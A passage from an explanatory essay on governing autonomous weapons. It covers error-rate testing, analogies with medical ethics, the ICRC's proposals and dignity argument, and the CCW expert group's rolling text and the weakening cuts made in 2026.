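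The later stages matter because a weapon can pass many tests without an error and still make wrongful attacks in the field. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 encounters with civilian vehicles and no wrongful attack, the rate could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, a munition that met 2,000 civilian vehicles in the field would wrongly attack about 20 of them. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without an error.

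Even those tests would be reliable only if they resembled the fighting. An enemy, unlike a disease, may deliberately disguise itself, for example by painting guns to look like farm machinery. Also, unlike patients in drug trials, the villagers have not volunteered.

Medical ethics committees are more independent than the officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The committees developed in large part in response to abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research law changed in the 1970s after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Today a committee can refuse to let a medical study begin. The weapons reviewers can also refuse approval, but they work for the department that wants the weapon.

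*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes that an independent board with members from different interested groups should turn defence principles into specific criteria. The board could not review each strike, but it could set the conditions for using the munition near villages. It would need real authority and members whose positions are secure. Galliott and colleagues recall that a dispute over the members of Google's AI ethics board ended it after barely more than a week.

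**Licensing** would address military accountability where it is weakest, among the people who write the software. A medical board can end a doctor's career, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working. Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems first. A licensed engineer might have to sign a statement of which vehicles the munition's detector confuses and in what conditions. That would also help with the tracing condition, because a named person would have to understand the weapon's limits. But large teams build these systems, and the signer could become a scapegoat for everyone else's mistakes.

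**Incident reporting** may be the most useful of the four and the hardest to apply to weapons. Hospital reporting systems collect near misses as well as injuries. Through a similar system, the people who designed Patriot training could have learned about the software's known mistakes. Crews using the munition would report every wrong match, including those where it broke off the attack in time.

But a doctor usually sees the patient again, while the munition's crew may never learn who was in the vehicle it hit. Mittelstadt notes that developers may never learn the results of their decisions either, and cites research linking distance from potential victims with more unethical behaviour. Armies also have reasons to keep failures secret, since an enemy could exploit them. Villagers, local hospitals and aid workers would therefore need their own way to submit reports. Somebody outside the unit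 would also need access to the classified records and the power to suspend the munition's use during an investigation.

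## The Red Cross proposals and the UN draft text on autonomous weapons

An army that sets up staged trials and an independent board for its own weapons cannot be sure that its enemies will do the same. The ICRC and a majority of the states in the CCW therefore want rules that bind every country. The ICRC made an ethical case for human control in 2018 and proposed specific rules in 2021. CCW states later spent three years on a text that addresses some of the same issues, but in November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

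### Agency and responsibility

In August 2017 the ICRC held a meeting of independent experts in Geneva on whether people may leave life-and-death decisions to machines. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) summarises the discussion and gives the organisation's own conclusions. It draws on the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war dating from 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants protected by "the principles of humanity" and the "public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether violating these is enough to make a weapon unlawful, but moral objections have often led to new law. For example, the ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity" in its campaign against blinding lasers, which CCW states banned in 1995.

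The ICRC argues for preserving human agency, meaning that the force a weapon uses should follow from what a person intended. A gunner who shells a bunker intends to destroy that particular bunker, but someone who sends a weapon to search a valley for bunkers all afternoon intends only to destroy whichever ones it finds, and may not know where they are or who is inside. The ICRC also argues that machines cannot bear moral responsibility, so people must keep enough of a role in each attack to bear it themselves.

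These arguments lead to a test for human control, which requires "a sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. The connection is a matter of degree, so a weapon that searches one hillside for ten minutes might pass, while one that searches the whole valley for an afternoon would fail.

### The dignity argument

The ICRC's third concern, human dignity, is harder to satisfy by shortening a search. The argument runs roughly as follows:

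1. Because people have dignity, it matters how others decide to kill them, as well as whether they do.
2. A decision to kill someone respects that person's dignity only if a human being makes it.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being decides to kill that person.
4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon that attacks people violates their dignity, even if the law permits the attack and a soldier would also have fired.

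The best objection is that war already kills people nobody has thought about. An artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't know who is in it, and a soldier may kill out of hatred. If the second premise rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out much ordinary warfare too. Being killed by a human is also no better for the victim, and a machine that killed fewer civilians would arguably show more respect for human life. The ICRC recognises this appeal to results as the main ethical case for autonomy.

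Defenders can reply that somebody did decide to shell that wood at that moment, and could have refused. With an autonomous weapon, people choose only a description, such as "adult carrying a rifle", and software applies it to whoever fits, so nobody gets the chance to hesitate over a particular man because he is asleep or about to throw his rifle away.

This is a good reply for weapons that search widely for people. It is weaker for a weapon that a commander launches at a trench just after scouts have confirmed that only enemy soldiers are in it, because that differs little from firing a shell. If dignity requires somebody to consider the person under attack, hurried human approvals also fail to respect it, such as those of an officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name on Lavender's list.

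### Turning the ICRC's rules into engineering

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others within limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situation. It also wants people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to switch them off in time.

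Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed boat packed with explosives to guard a bay against enemy landing craft. The boat travels at 15 metres per second and picks its own targets. Fishing boats and a ferry also use the bay. The ICRC's rules are not engineering specifications, but engineers could apply them to the boat in ways like these:

| ICRC rule | What engineers could build | How testers could check it |
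|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Targeting software that cannot change after testing | Write down beforehand what the boat will attack in each trial, then compare |
| No targeting of people | A target library without human shapes, body heat or phone signals | Put heated dummies in the water and in dinghies, and confirm that the boat never attacks them |
| Type of target | A locked list of particular landing craft | Show it ferries, trawlers and barges from every angle and in bad weather |
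| Duration | A timer, separate from the main computer, that disarms the explosives after 20 minutes | Crash the main computer and confirm that the timer still works |
| Area | A boundary that the boat checks with two kinds of navigation | Feed it false satellite positions |
| Situation | A lock that prevents launch until the crew has recorded a recent search for civilian vessels | Send in a trawler after the search and see whether anyone notices |
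| Human supervision | Live video, an abort button and automatic shutdown if the link fails | Measure how late an operator can still stop an attack |

Some of these limits need a margin. Suppose an operator takes four seconds to recognise a trawler and press the button, and the boat takes another two to respond. At 15 metres per second, the boat will travel 90 metres in that time, so the display must show the operator the target well before the boat is 90 metres from it. If the navigation can be wrong by 50 metres and the boat needs 100 metres to stop, it must start stopping 150 metres inside the boundary.

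The timer and the boundary are fairly easy to build. Predictability is harder to achieve because it depends on the boat's surroundings as well as the boat itself. The same software might behave as expected in a closed military harbour but do something nobody foresaw among 60 trawlers at the start of the fishing season.

In August 2026, the ICRC suggested wording for its proposed ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A weapon that homes in on a particular person's phone would arguably fall under the last part.

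The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Some risk remains even when a gun guards a mined and fenced border strip where no civilian ever goes, because a soldier could try to surrender there and the country that built the gun could move it somewhere else.

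The dignity argument does not fully explain why the ban should cover only autonomous weapons that target people, since a weapon that targets landing craft will kill the people aboard just as surely as one that targets soldiers on the beach. The ICRC's 2018 report accepted that ethical concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people. The better reason for treating the two differently is practical. A landing craft is recognisably military, while software would have to judge from appearance and behaviour whether a person is a fighter.

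For the same reason, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude things that become targets because of how an enemy uses them, such as a bus that carries troops for a day. The restriction could put armies at a considerable disadvantage, since an enemy could protect its ammunition from autonomous attack by moving it in ordinary vans. However, those vans are the targets that a weapon is most likely to confuse with civilian ones, and a person could still choose to attack them.

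### From guiding principles to a rolling text

CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review new weapons and consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. They also agreed not to describe the weapons as if they were human. The states accepted that people and machines could interact in various ways, but they set no limits on targets, time or area.

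In 2023 the states asked their expert group for something closer to a treaty text, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it had met formally for 30 days over three years, using a "rolling text" that he revised as states commented on it. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. In a joint paper, UNODA (2025), supporters of the text called its structure a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

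The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term that Article 36 and the ICRC prefer. "Context-appropriate" meant that the human role could vary. For example, defending a warship against missiles far out at sea might require less human involvement than guarding a bay with a ferry in it.

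The draft described what this would require over a weapon's life. For the explosive boat, it would have worked roughly like this:

- *Before deployment*, lawyers review the boat, and review it again if a change significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. Engineers test it, including in realistic simulations, and reduce unintended bias in its data. The navy trains crews in what the boat can and cannot do, and takes steps against automation bias.
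- *When planning a mission*, a person assesses the legal obligations. Commanders limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks.
- *During the mission*, the boat cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning as it goes. People can deactivate it in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- *Afterwards*, the state investigates possible violations of the law and holds individuals accountable.

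Because the measure said "and/or", a boat that nobody could recall would still have met it if the boat disabled itself after 20 minutes. "Context-appropriate" control therefore did not always require a human on the loop. In den Bosch had raised this possibility at an earlier consultation. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. That is close to the American view that a commander's judgement before launch can be enough. The ICRC's proposals are stricter because they call for supervision as well as limits set in advance.

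The draft said that states "should" take most of these measures. Its prohibitions were worded more firmly, but several repeated existing law. For instance, it banned the use of autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law), which that law already forbids. Human Rights Watch, in *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. Under the December draft, a state that used such a system would fail to do what it should, but the weapon would not clearly be illegal.

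### The cuts of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus after sessions that ran into the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is the 4th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still required human control and judgement and restricted weapons that cannot comply with the law, but Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons or ethical considerations, and it referred only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts had referred to international law in general.

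The references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were also removed. They had been cut once before, from the December draft, but were back by July. The day before the report was adopted, in den Bosch acknowledged, apparently about this passage, that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed legal language. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, records that he had tried to save the passage by explaining the terms more fully.

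Losing traceability could leave investigators without the records they need after a mistaken attack. Some of the substance of predictability survived. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. But this understanding is harder to test than a rule that engineers could express as a number.

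The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, leaving the matter to possible future negotiations. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

The key phrase also changed. On 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement, urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the evening of adoption, "judgment" and "control" both remained, but the Turkish delegate was referring to "control and human judgment". Read strictly, that wording does not specify who or what exercises the control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless describes the result as affirming human control, so the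 change may matter less than the cuts.

States also disagree about how much the report requires of them. According to the UN transcript of that evening, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also said that "must" in the report only reflects duties each state already has. Austria accepted the report too but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". The report is the first detailed text on these weapons that Russia, the United States and the supporters of a treaty have all accepted, partly because each could interpret it differently.

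### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW states met again in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

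During the conference the figure reached 98. The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all of them as supporters, while Jurist describes them as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, and being open to one is a weaker commitment than supporting it, so the rise from 76 to 98 may overstate the growth in support. Whatever the count, one state can block the other 127 because the CCW decides by consensus.

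Magnus Løvold, who writes critically about disarmament talks, describes one week of them in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia held up the agenda on Monday. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of it was in square brackets, which mark wording that states disagree about. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, but hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.

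Treaty supporters made concessions through the night. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions", but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

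The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after they finish drafting it. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

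Switzerland has a point, because the group's last task was to formulate *elements* of an instrument and it must now produce the instrument itself. But the states that removed wording in September can do so again at every stage, including the decision on legal form. A country that wants no treaty can take part for two years, weaken the text and still refuse to make it binding.

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, but the Assembly could open treaty negotiations. Willing countries could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but China, Russia and the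 United States never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would not bind some of the states most able to build them.

### Does existing law suffice?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said that human control is important but each state should choose its form, and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text.

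This case has a stronger version than either country needs to rely on. The laws of war have dealt with aircraft, submarines and guided missiles because their main rules concern what happens to people, whatever the technology. If the explosive boat sinks a ferry because its crew launched it carelessly, the crew has broken existing law. A treaty written around today's machines might become outdated, or ban a weapon that would have spared civilians. Inspectors would struggle to enforce it, since a drone that needs human approval for every attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and an update can turn the first into the second overnight. A law-abiding country could then give up an advantage that its enemies secretly kept.

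Those who want new law reply that general duties don't settle how much human control is enough. One navy might let its boat search for 20 minutes and another for three days, and both could sincerely claim to be taking feasible precautions. Austria warned that without a common rule there would be "a myriad of national approaches". ThePrint also reports a concern that existing law, which places duties on states and individuals, may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does. States have added specific rules to general ones before. The laws of war had long forbidden unnecessary suffering when CCW states banned blinding lasers by name in 1995.

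Enforcement is difficult under both existing and new law because inspectors cannot see inside a drone's software, but a time limit at least gives them something to compare with the record of an attack. Under Russia's position, human control is important for obeying the law, but each state may define it, so a state can meet the requirement by choosing a weak definition. New law seems most useful for limits that people would disagree about in good faith, such as duration and types of target, and much less useful where it repeats existing prohibitions.

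Existing law allows attacks on enemy soldiers, so states that want to outlaw autonomous attacks on them need a new rule. So far they have failed to get one into the text. The ICRC points out that the July draft had no ban on targeting people and no longer contained an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature.

### What the text leaves out

The expert group works within the CCW, which governs weapons in armed conflict. Its text would therefore not cover a police force that used an autonomous weapon against rioters in peacetime, which is one of the uses the ICRC fears. Human rights law would apply, and it allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. But the September report removed the wider references to international law that might have connected the text to human rights law. It also omits the risk of these weapons reaching other users, which Armenia had asked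 the group to address.

The largest omission is decision-support software, which falls outside the group's description because an officer formally approves each target, however quickly. A program that proposes targets could fall under the description if it sent its list straight to a drone. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon, and Sari warns on EJIL: Talk! that the looser final wording might require a military to review some sensors and analysis software as parts of a weapon. The military could probably avoid this by having a person approve each target.

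To extend the rules to decision-support software, states would first need to define it by what it does, such as nominating people or objects for attack. Otherwise the rules might also cover software for maps, weather forecasts and fuel planning. States would then need standards for the person who approves the targets. That person would need access to the evidence behind a recommendation, enough time to examine it and real authority to refuse.

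Any such rule would have to account for the number of recommendations. If an officer needs 30 minutes to check a target properly, they can check 16 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 100 targets a day, checking them all would take seven officers. A unit with two officers could check only 32 and would have to refrain from attacking the rest. Reviewers could test compliance by adding known mistakes to the list and counting how many the officers caught.

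Parts of the December draft would adapt well to decision support. It called for understandable displays, training in a system's limits and measures against automation bias, which matter at least as much to an officer reading a list of names as to the crew of an autonomous boat. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle, because armies guard their intelligence sources even more closely than their weapons. States might accept a duty to test and keep records but refuse to let outsiders see the results. Another obstacle is that the group's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and any state could block the addition of decision support.
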